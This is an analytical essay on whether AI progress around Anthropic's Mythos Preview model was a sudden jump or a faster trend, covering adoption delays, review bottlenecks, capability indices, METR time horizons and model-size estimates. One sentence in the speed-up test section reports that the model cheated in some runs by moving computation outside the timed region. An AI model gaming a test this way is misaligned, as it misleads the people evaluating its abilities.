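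Results also depend on who uses the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that sessions succeeded more often when the user knew more about the subject. Job titles mattered much less, and on coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeeded at nearly the same rate as software engineers.

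New users can also hide a change among experienced ones. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest Claude Code turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, while nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same. Anthropic says it would expect this stability in a fast-growing product, because new users have less experience and give Claude less freedom.

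Suppose the judge wrongly passes 10% of failed sessions and wrongly fails 10% of successful ones. A true rise from 20% to 82.5% would then appear as a rise from 26% to 76%. Constant error rates like these shrink a jump but don't spread it out over time. A change in the error rates would be more serious. For example, if Anthropic replaced the judge with a more lenient model partway through, the success rate would step up without any improvement in the work. The essay does not identify the judge model, and the check on judge bias it describes applies to the test of proposing next steps, not to session success.

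The judge's verdict also depends partly on the user, because a session that needed corrections counts as a failure, and users correct only the mistakes they notice. Anthropic reports that for a year its staff have steadily become less likely to correct Claude, redirect it or take over from it. The most obvious explanation is that Claude makes fewer mistakes, but staff may also check it less as they come to trust it, and the essay doesn't separate the two effects. A steady decline also fits a year of gradual improvement better than a single step at Mythos Preview.

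### How long people take to use a better model

Averages, ceilings and judging errors affect only the measurement. The rest of the critic's explanation is about a real delay. If some sessions use the old model and some the new one, the observed success rate is a weighted average:

$$S(t) = \bigl(1 - a(t)\bigr)\,s_{\text{old}} + a(t)\,s_{\text{new}}$$

Here a(t) is the share of sessions that use the new model at time t. Suppose the old model succeeds 26% of the time and the new one 76%, and neither rate changes. If the new model handles 20% of sessions in the first month, 50% in the second and 80% in the third, the observed success rate is 36%, then 51%, then 66%.

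Learning adds a second delay, because s_new rises as people get used to the new model. Suppose people succeed in only 56% of their sessions with the new model in the first month, then 66%, then 76%. The observed rates become 32%, 46% and 66%. An analyst who saw only these rates could not tell how much of the rise came from switching and how much from learning.

The date when an analyst expects the jump also matters. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before the April announcement, so an analyst who looked for a jump at the announcement would find that the measures had started rising before then, and might conclude that the release had little to do with the rise.

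*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to show how a sudden jump can look gradual when people start using AI at different times. Each simulated developer's output is flat, jumps on the day they first use AI, and then climbs. The jump is easy to see when developers are lined up by their date of first use, but the average rises smoothly when they are lined up by one shared date, such as a company announcement.

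The real data in their study come from an unnamed software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, which colleagues can review before it is merged.) The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Their main analysis included the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. Of these, 451 started using AI tools and 113 never did. The researchers compared each adopter's output before and after first using AI, then subtracted the change in output over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

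Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Part of that rise was a company-wide trend, so He and colleagues prefer a more conservative estimate, that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output changed little when the company announced the target. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the effect then grew with use. In their month-by-month analysis, AI multiplied output by 1.51 after three months, 1.55 after six and 1.99 after nine.

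The full benefit took most of a year to appear, which seems to support the critic, but the developers' tools also changed during that year. Most of the later growth occurred six to nine months after a developer started, which for someone who started in July 2025 was January to April 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Practice and better models would both have raised that developer's output over those months.

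He and colleagues tried to separate the two and couldn't. Using a statistical model, they estimated that Sonnet 4.5 lowered output by 12%, Opus 4.5 lowered it by another 19%, and Opus 4.6 raised it by 85%. They then tested an invented release in August 2025, when no new model had come out, and found a 21% fall. No release could have caused that fall, so the method is picking up other changes over the year.

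The study has other limits. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and productive people may use AI more. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who haven't yet adopted, put the average gain at 14% and 18% instead of 42%, and neither smaller figure is statistically significant at the 5% level. The company also paid for unlimited AI use, so the researchers think its results are better treated as an upper bound than as typical of the industry.

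A much larger study points to better models rather than practice. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, with similar developers from exactly one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers in the same year could have been using AI without leaving a public trace. To separate practice from better models, they looked at developers who adopted a tool within three weeks of its release. For those who adopted Claude Code, the effect on output fell after the first burst of activity, held steady under Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and rose sharply once Opus 4.5 was released.

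They compared this with people who took up GitHub Copilot in 2022, when it only completed lines of code as the user typed. The model behind it didn't change during the period they studied, and after an early spike, its effect on output didn't grow. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models explain most of the later growth in the effect of coding agents. The comparison is imperfect because there is much less to learn about accepting a suggested line than about directing an agent. Their chart for Claude Code also covers only a few weeks of Opus 4.5. Still, if these developers had mainly been learning, they should have improved gradually, but they changed abruptly after months on a plateau.

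If that is right, a new model can produce a step in people's work within weeks, as the critic's outside-jump reading supposes. But the critic can then no longer attribute months of further growth to slow learning, and would have to explain that growth by averaging, newer models or something else.

People can also respond too strongly at first. Among the GitHub developers, activity rose sharply in the week after adoption and then fell back. The same thing happened with two tools without AI features. Output rose by 137% in the week after people subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid account, but the effect then disappeared. For Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different machines, an initial 413% increase shrank to 23%. People often adopt a tool when they are about to start a busy period, so a spike just after a new model arrives may exaggerate the model's effect.

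### Code waiting for review

Even a developer who learns to use a new model immediately may not merge more code straight away, because someone has to review it first. Review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, and the company's chart counts only merged code, so a jump in how fast developers write code would appear on the chart late.

Suppose engineers write 100 changes a week, reviewers can just keep up, and a new model suddenly raises the number written to 200. Review capacity grows by only 10 changes a week, so the company merges 110 in the first week, 120 in the second, and 200 in the tenth. By then, 450 changes are waiting. If capacity keeps growing at the same pace while reviewers clear the queue, merges climb to 290 in week 19 and then fall back to 200. The number of merged changes therefore grows steadily for 19 weeks after a single jump in the number written, and it peaks well above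 the new rate of 200.

In the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, but reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by handing review to AI. The share of pull requests that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Human reviewers commented on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%.

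The queue for careful human review was still slower in 2026 than before the surge. The slowest tenth of changes in that queue originally took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours, then fell to around 73. AI-written changes also took 22% longer overall than comparable changes by the same author in the same month.

The share of changes that reviewers reversed did not rise, so He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They couldn't measure slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. Not every project has a review queue. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review.

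Anthropic has an automated reviewer too. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. If automated review lets a company merge code that would otherwise have waited, the code chart can rise even when the model that writes the code hasn't changed. That could explain part of the growth in the second quarter, but Anthropic doesn't publish the length of its review queue.

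The bottleneck affects the size of a jump as well as its timing. Demirer and colleagues measured output at several stages and found that the effect of AI shrank at each successive stage. With all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone), developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits (saved bundles of related changes), the study's main measure of coding activity, rose by 180%. The number of projects rose by 50%, and the number of releases (finished versions that users can install) by only 30%. Anthropic's chart uses lines of code, the measure on which the effect was largest.

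The economists explain this with a model in which each stage combines AI output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning one is a poor replacement for the other. When the elasticity is below 1, even an unlimited supply of AI-written code raises final output by only a finite amount, because people still have to do the later stages.

Their figures cover only public projects and average each developer's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 200. The gain from agents that work alongside the developer was 217% for the least active quarter of developers and 62% for the most active quarter, which Anthropic's full-time engineers probably resemble more. The estimate for releases also leaves out most of the sample, because it excludes everyone who hadn't published a release in the weeks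 before adopting the tool.

### Telling these effects apart

Plotting sessions by model instead of by date would remove much of what makes a jump look gradual. If both models' success rates stay flat, with the new model's higher, and only their shares of sessions change, the capability jumped and people switched gradually. If the new model's rate rises with each user's experience, people are learning to use it. If both rates rise together, the cause must lie outside the models, because a model that Anthropic has not changed can't have improved. Easier tasks, better tools around the model or a more lenient judge would each raise both rates.

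However, engineers choose which model to use and may keep the old one for simple jobs. The old model's success rate would then rise because the harder work had gone to the new one. A company could avoid this by randomly assigning sessions to the two models for a few weeks after each release. Recording which model each person used may not be enough. He and colleagues doubt that this would have solved their problem, because developers adopted each new model over several months while also using AI more every month.

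Following users of one model for a long time gives a direct estimate of how much they learn. The group who used GitHub Copilot in 2022 is a rare example. Companies now replace their models every few months, and most users switch before anyone can measure how much they would have improved with the old one. Anthropic could ask some engineers to stay with one model after its successor arrives, though this would make them somewhat less productive. It could also have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

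Adoption does not affect tests with a fixed protocol. Anthropic has two such tests, one in which each new model speeds up a training program and one that uses 129 research moments. Both produce one result per model, so a plot of the results against time has steps whether or not progress is steady. A difference between Mythos Preview and the model before it is evidence of a jump only if it is larger than the earlier pace of improvement would have produced in the time between them.

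## Whether the data show a jump, a faster trend or neither

The speed-up test scores of Claude Opus 4 and Mythos Preview could reflect either a sudden jump or a steady climb. Scores for the models in between can show which it was. Anthropic gives two such scores in the Mythos Preview system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks.

| Model | Date | Average speed-up | Doublings per month since the previous model | Running time left |
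|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | about 3× | | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5× | 0.40 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34× | 0.43 | 3% |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 51.9× | 0.30 | 2% |

Up to Opus 4.6, the speed-up doubled about every ten weeks. At that pace, it would have reached about 60 times by April. Mythos Preview reached 52 times, slightly below that trend.

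The speed-up doesn't jump at Mythos Preview on other scales either. Measured as a plain multiple, it rose by 13.5 in the six months to Opus 4.5, by 17.5 in the next ten weeks to Opus 4.6, and by 17.9 in the following two months to Mythos Preview, so the pace picked up at Opus 4.6. Measured by remaining running time, most of the progress came with Opus 4.5, which cut running time from a third of the original to 6%.

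The scores climbed steadily, though a program can run only as fast as the hardware allows, so a much better model may have had little left to improve. In some runs, Mythos Preview cheated by moving the calculation out of the part of the program that the test timed, and Anthropic excluded those runs.

### Five tests with a step

The same system card gives scores for five other automated research tests, and these look quite different.

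| Test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel, best run | 252× | 190× | 399× |
| Forecasting a time series, error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 |
| Training a four-legged robot, highest score | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Writing a compiler, share of complex tests passed | 69% | 66% | 77% |
| Internal research suite | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.650 |

On all five, Opus 4.6 scored about the same as Opus 4.5 or worse, and Mythos Preview then made a large gain. These results would have supported the critic of Anthropic's essay better than the speed-up test does.

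But ten weeks between two models is a short plateau. The kernel and robot scores come from the best run, so a single lucky attempt can raise them. On the kernel test, Opus 4.6 reached a 427-fold speedup when Anthropic gave it an experimental scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools and sees results. That beats Mythos Preview's score with the standard scaffold, so changing the older model's scaffold improved the score at least as much as switching to the new model did.

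The results of the test on 129 research moments fall somewhere in between. Opus 4.5 beat the human's choice 51% of the time, Opus 4.6 55% and Mythos Preview 64%. Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, scored 59%. A gap of four percentage points is only about five moments, so the differences between neighbouring models could easily be due to chance.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

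An index that combines many tests should be less sensitive to the choice of any one of them. Anthropic calculates its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it calls the AECI. Both indices use item response theory, a method that estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model at the same time. In the form that Epoch AI uses for an index of maths benchmarks, the probability that model i answers question j correctly is:

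$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, θ − b is the log-odds of a correct answer. On a benchmark of 100 such questions, going from 95 to 99 correct answers takes a gain in ability of about 1.7, while going from 50 to 54 takes 0.16.

Easy benchmarks are a poor measure of how far ahead a strong model is. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's score has large error bars. The index used to calculate the score draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could raise or lower Mythos Preview's score.

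To look for acceleration, Anthropic keeps only the models that set a new company record, fits one straight line up to a chosen model and another after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. Placing the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview gave ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes for the lowest and highest ratios: growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6. Depending on the break, the same scores can support a claim that the rate of progress nearly doubled or more than quadrupled.

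A jump produces this spread without any change in the underlying pace. Suppose capability rises by g points a year, and the newest model sits J points above that line. If an analyst draws a line to the new model from an earlier model that was on the trend, the slope of that line is:

$$g + \frac{J}{T}$$

T is the number of years between the two models. The jump stays the same size, but the later the break, the shorter the time the analyst divides it by.

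Anthropic later published both numbers in the system card for Opus 4.7, which is quoted in a comment under *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. The trend through Opus 4.6, based on eight models, is 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it. If the trend changed at Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview, the new slope is 13.6 + 5.8/0.167, or about 48 points a year, which is 3.6 times the old rate. If it changed at Opus 4.5, 4.4 months before Mythos Preview, the slope is about 29 points a year, or 2.2 times the old rate. If it changed a full year before, the slope is 19, or 1.4 times. Anthropic's own fits also use the models between the break and the end, so its figures differ, but they too are higher when the break is later.

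The formula also magnifies errors. If Mythos Preview's true score were 3 points lower, the slope from Opus 4.6 would fall by 18 points a year. Even a model just 1 point above the trend line, released two months after the last one, would seem to show progress at 1.4 times the old rate. To check for this problem, Anthropic recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release and looked at whether every new model had seemed to break the trend when it arrived.

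One new score can't separate a jump from a faster trend, because a single number has to determine two unknowns. The 5.8 points could be all jump, all extra slope, or any mixture of the two. The mixtures differ in what they predict for later models:

| Explanation of the 5.8 points | Expected distance above the old trend in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Jump only | 5.8 points |
| Half jump, half faster trend since Opus 4.6 | 14.5 points |
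| Faster trend since Opus 4.5, no jump | 13.7 points |
| Faster trend since Opus 4.6, no jump | 23 points |

The next score, from Opus 4.7, was only 1.0 point above the old line. The commenter took this as a sign that Mythos Preview had not sped up research enough to improve the next Opus, but nine days is too short to infer that with much confidence. The result does show that the jump was specific to Mythos Preview and not common to all of Anthropic's releases that spring. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* concludes that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier, but predicts that later progress will stay faster than before.

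### Later models, including unreleased ones

METR's investigators had scores up to October 2026 for models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three of them by codename. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October.

Globaia, a site that publishes charts on global trends, reports that in METR's chart the AECI rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. A year at the faster rate puts Anthropic about 14 points above its old trend. That is much more than the 5.8 points a jump alone would give, and much less than the 23 points from a new slope starting at Opus 4.6. It is close to both middle rows of the table, which are half a jump plus a faster trend, and a faster trend that began at Opus 4.5. Because those two give almost the same result, results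 from the later models rule out the extremes but don't show whether a distinct jump occurred at Mythos Preview.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and reached a similar view. METR's data count against a jump and nothing else, but they fit well with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. That would still be a faster trend, though well short of METR's 1.9.

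The evidence against a jump alone is also weaker than METR's main estimate suggests. Suppose models had arrived evenly over the year after October 2025, and the only change was a jump of 5.8 points halfway through. A line that starts on the old trend and fits the new scores as closely as possible would rise by about 21.5 points a year, or 1.4 times the old rate. METR's 95% confidence interval starts at 1.5, so it only just excludes that figure. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the other ways METR tried of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate.

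It is also unclear how much the unreleased models add. Anthropic estimated about 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and thezvi attributes the rise to 1.9 to the newer internal models. But dprkay points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share their dates with released models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year. The strongest evidence for a lasting change therefore comes from the last few scores, where a single unusual model can affect the trend most.

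METR fitted a straight line to the period after October 2025. Even if that line is steeper than the earlier trend, it can show only that the rate rose once, not that it is still rising, as it would be if each gain sped up the next. Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman make this objection in *Scheme* to METR's report, which Globaia summarises. A single rise in the pace fits the scores as well as a self-reinforcing loop does.

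Data from 2027 should distinguish a steady faster pace from self-reinforcing progress. According to Globaia, if the current pace holds, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old rate, or about 30 AECI points. If progress feeds on itself, a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives four to five years of progress at the old rate, or 60 to 75 points. A gap that large would be clear despite the index's error bars.

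### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Anthropic and METR both compared an earlier straight line with a later one. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested a wider range of shapes on data from the whole industry. It used four metrics: the public ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of maths benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which a model has to submit working code for machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each:

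| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Two separate lines, for reasoning models and for others | one line each | Can jump and change rate when reasoning models arrive |
| A line with at most one break | the data choose the date | Changes once, or not at all |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
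| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | y = a + beᶜᵗ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

A flexible curve will usually fit past data better than a simple one, whether or not it describes the real process. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted scores not used to fit them, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. For the public index, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured the error in its predictions of later scores. It then added the next observation, fitted the curves again and repeated this through the rest of the data. The main test was the average error over the following six months, though Epoch AI also checked the next score alone and periods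 of three, nine and twelve months.

Epoch AI repeated the comparison with four versions of the data. The first included only models that set a record on release, and the second included the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third used the best available score on every day, and the fourth joined record scores with straight lines so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. Epoch AI also left out single observations or blocks of days to see whether the best curve changed.

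On three of the four metrics, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models starts higher and is steeper, so the industry apparently had both a jump and a faster trend in 2024. Both may also have happened at Mythos Preview.

The fourth metric, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. The test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not focused on these conditions in recent training. It also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so it might miss a real change.

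Several curves that bend upwards also predicted the first three metrics well, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. So the comparison can't show whether the rate rose once or is still rising.

The winning shape, which gives reasoning models a separate line, also benefits from hindsight. No one could have known to draw that line in June 2024, because the first reasoning models came out that September. All three metrics that accelerated concentrate on programming and maths, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to do better. Progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

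The change is hard to date even with two years of later scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the growth rate of the public index rose by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and that the growth rate of METR's time horizon rose by 40% in October 2024. Since these dates for the 2024 change are six months apart, the date of a change inferred from a single model from April 2026 must be even less certain.

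### Mythos Preview on the public index

Soon after Mythos Preview was announced, Epoch AI had no official score for it. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reported an outside estimate of about 161, which he considered on trend. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 by definition. On Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, the best model would have scored about 159 in April 2026, about 2 points below the estimate for Mythos Preview.

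Todd contrasted this with Anthropic's index, on which Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two months, and asked which index to trust. But a reader pointed out that both results came from the same data. The writer Ramez Naam had produced the estimate of 161 by converting Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale to compare Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google.

The size of the jump depends on which trend Mythos Preview is compared with. If it scored 161 and was 5.8 points above Anthropic's own trend, that trend stood at about 155, while the best models in the industry were on course for 159. A company that has fallen behind can rise far above its own trend and only reach the level the industry would have reached anyway. The estimate therefore suggests that AI progress as a whole hardly sped up in April 2026, but it adds no new evidence about what happened inside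 Anthropic.

The conversion may be slightly off. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that Naam's graph has the wrong public score for an older model, Claude 3 Opus. Todd heard that 161 was probably a little too high because Anthropic had set the improved October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 points instead of the original. This mistake can stretch the scale and inflate later scores. If the improved version belongs at 133, for example, it is 17 points below GPT-5 at 150, but the mistake makes the gap 20. Every later gain then looks 18% larger, and correcting for this lowers 161 to about 159. Slope ratios would not change, because the stretch affects both slopes equally.

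The two indices can also differ because they combine different tests. Todd guesses that Anthropic's index has more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, while maths has more influence at the top of Epoch AI's. He would give Anthropic's index more weight, since agentic coding matters more for a feedback loop. But Anthropic may train its models with its internal benchmarks in mind, which would inflate its newer models' scores. The link between the internal and public scores also depends on only a few shared tests.

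METR found a similar gap between Anthropic and the industry in its later analysis. When it added models from all developers to the AECI data, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny and Globaia report two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's models may have been behind the best models in 2025, so part of the 1.9 would reflect catching up, and 1.4 would be more accurate. Alternatively, other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. That would have inflated their old scores and made 1.4 too low.

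In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues for something close to the first explanation. On the public index, OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when its models made up most of the frontier. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company has sped up once, with a roughly straight trend before and after. If AI-written code had added a second acceleration on top of the first, the frontier would now be moving at about four times its original pace. On this view, Anthropic's faster trend is real, but it began before Mythos Preview and repeats what had already happened at OpenAI.

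This fits the timing of METR's break, but the data for a single company are sparse, as nostalgebraist admits. The pattern also doesn't show why Anthropic's pace changed.

The public frontier has since moved above its earlier trend. Globaia puts the best score in November 2026 at 174, for Claude Fable 5.2. That is 24 points above GPT-5's 150 about 15 months earlier, a rate of 19 points a year. At the earlier rate of 14 points a year, the frontier would have reached about 168. The 6-point excess is as large as Mythos Preview's on Anthropic's index and has the same weakness of depending on the newest model. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro, the record holder a year earlier, was 7 points wide. Globaia raises the question of whether the November rise is a one-off or the start of a steeper climb, but one model isn't enough to tell on either index.

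### Time horizons beyond the longest tasks

METR's time horizon should have been a good independent check on Mythos Preview. It is based on software tasks with known human completion times, so its unit is less arbitrary than an index point. Before METR published its result, Todd used Anthropic's index to predict a 50% time horizon of around 40 hours, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used the same index to predict 87 hours.

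Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Globaia gives the doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, so two months of progress at that rate would have raised the horizon to about 17 hours. A result of 40 hours or more would therefore have been strong evidence of a jump.

METR's data put the frontier time horizon at roughly 17 hours in April 2026. That fits the old trend but is not clear evidence for it, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic quotes METR's finding as "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure. The longest task takes a human 30 hours, according to Todd. When a model completes most of the long tasks, there are few failures from which to calculate its limit. A model with a true horizon of 40 hours might have produced much the same result as one with a horizon of 17.

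The time horizon therefore neither confirms nor rules out a jump at Mythos Preview, and it has become less useful for later models. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Time horizons would show a steeper trend from now on only if METR's new tasks were long enough that the best models regularly failed them.

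## Whether a larger model explains the jump

The critic of Anthropic's essay bet that Mythos Preview is so capable because it is much larger than its predecessors. Anthropic has never published how much compute it used to train the model, so nobody outside the company can confirm this or rule it out. The available clues point to a larger model, but comparisons with other models suggest that size accounts for only part of the gain.

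### Estimates of the model's size

According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, leaked material placed Mythos Preview in a new tier of Claude models named Capybara, larger and smarter than the Opus tier. If accurate, this would show that Mythos Preview is larger than the Opus models, but not how much larger.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated, from Anthropic's overall supply of computing power, that training took about 10²⁷ FLOP. A commenter on Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) shows how one can arrive at such a number. In late 2025, each leading AI company had chips drawing one to two gigawatts. Suppose a company put 300 megawatts into a single training run. That is enough for about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together perform up to 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second at 8-bit precision. If the chips do useful work 40% of the time, a run of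 three months (7.9 million seconds) comes to:

$$4 \times 10^{20} \times 0.4 \times 7.9 \times 10^{6} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{27}$$

None of these inputs comes from Anthropic, and halving the power or the training time halves the result. The calculation shows what a company of Anthropic's size could have put into one model, which may differ from what Anthropic actually put in.

Even if the guess is right, 10²⁷ FLOP is roughly what Epoch AI's long-run trend in training compute predicts for a leading model of that date. Mythos Preview would then be unusually large only for Anthropic, and only if earlier Claude models were below the industry trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found no reliable compute estimates for recent models to show whether they were.

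The same commenter estimates the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Large models now use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token (a word or part of a word). Training takes about 6 operations per active parameter per token. The commenter assumes that a developer gets the most from its compute by training on 120 tokens per active parameter. A model with N active parameters then needs 6 × N × 120N = 720N² operations, so 10²⁷ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 1.2 trillion active parameters this way. The commenter guesses, based on the memory of the chips Anthropic uses, that Mythos Preview has 10 trillion parameters in total and Opus 4 has 3 trillion.

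Other readers disputed the method because it gives GPT-5 between 300 and 900 billion parameters, while Nvidia's chief executive had recently shown slides about a GPT model with 2 trillion. One of them also reported that Elon Musk had put Opus at about 5 trillion parameters, which would make Mythos Preview only twice as large.

Prices suggest a bigger difference. Opus 4.7 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the same as Opus 4.6, according to *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much, which would fit a model about five times as large. But a company can also charge more because it is short of chips, or because customers will pay more for a better model.

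Test scores are less direct evidence. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* points to a dramatic improvement on tests such as SimpleQA, which ask for isolated facts, and calls this unsurprising in "a new big base model". Longer reasoning can help a model solve a maths problem, but it can't recover a fact that the model never stored, and larger models store more. Better training data could also have raised the scores. I still consider the scores stronger evidence of size than the price, because commercial decisions don't affect them.

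### What a larger model should add to the index

The Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e, or 2.72, according to the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues take from Epoch AI's data. For any other ratio of compute, the expected gain is:

$$\Delta \text{ECI} = 6.5 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{new compute}}{\text{old compute}}\right)$$

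Doubling compute adds 4.5 points, and a tenfold increase adds 15.

Greenblatt measured the chart in the Mythos Preview system card and put Opus 4.6 at 152.6 and Mythos Preview at 161.0 on Anthropic's version of the index. A gain of 8 points requires e^(8/6.5), or 3.4, times as much effective compute, and the 8.4-point gain he measured requires 3.6 times as much. Anthropic's earlier trend would have added about 2.3 points over the two months between the models. The 5.8 points by which Mythos Preview beat the trend require only 2.4 times as much effective compute.

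The same formula applies to the guesses about size. Compute grew in proportion to the model's size if Anthropic trained the larger model on the same amount of data, and with the square of its size if Anthropic increased the data in the same proportion.

| Basis of the guess | Size relative to Opus | Points gained with the same data | Points gained with proportionally more data |
|---|---|---|---|
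| The commenter's Mythos Preview and Musk's Opus | 2× | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| The commenter's figures for both | 3.3× | 7.8 | 15.6 |
| Price | 5× | 10.5 | 20.9 |

Only the smallest of these six gains falls well short of 8 points, so size could have produced the whole jump. But the largest gain is about two and a half times what Mythos Preview achieved, so either the guess behind it is too high or the formula is wrong for a model like this one.

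One weakness of the formula is that its slope comes from Epoch AI's data, while the 8 points come from Anthropic's index. The two indices have different zero points, though a point seems to be worth about the same on each. A reader of Greenblatt's post lists Epoch AI's scores for Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as 143, 147 and 155, while Greenblatt's readings from Anthropic's chart are 140.5, 144.6 and 152.6. The difference is 2.4 or 2.5 points for all three, so it barely affects the gain from one model to another. But three models is a small sample, and all of them score below Mythos Preview, at whose level fewer tests are hard enough to be useful.

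Better methods also raise effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from 3-fold for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, to 10-fold for the whole process. Two months of ordinary progress in methods would then account for 1.2 to 2.5 of the 8 points, and a breakthrough could account for more.

The slope is also uncertain, because developers have published few compute figures since 2024. Newer models also tend to use both more compute and better methods, so a simple comparison can credit compute with gains that came from methods.

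Greenblatt's expectations offer some support for the explanation that a larger model caused the jump. He thought the new generation of models would come largely from more or better pretraining. After the announcement, he wrote that he would have expected Mythos Preview to bring five to nine months of progress over Opus 4.6, and he put the actual figure at about eight. He admits that he hadn't written the forecast down beforehand.

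### Anthropic's credit to human research

In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic instead writes that the gains it can identify are "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence about the cause, but also the evidence it is least able to back up in public, because the details would reveal sensitive research. It gave external reviewers more detail.

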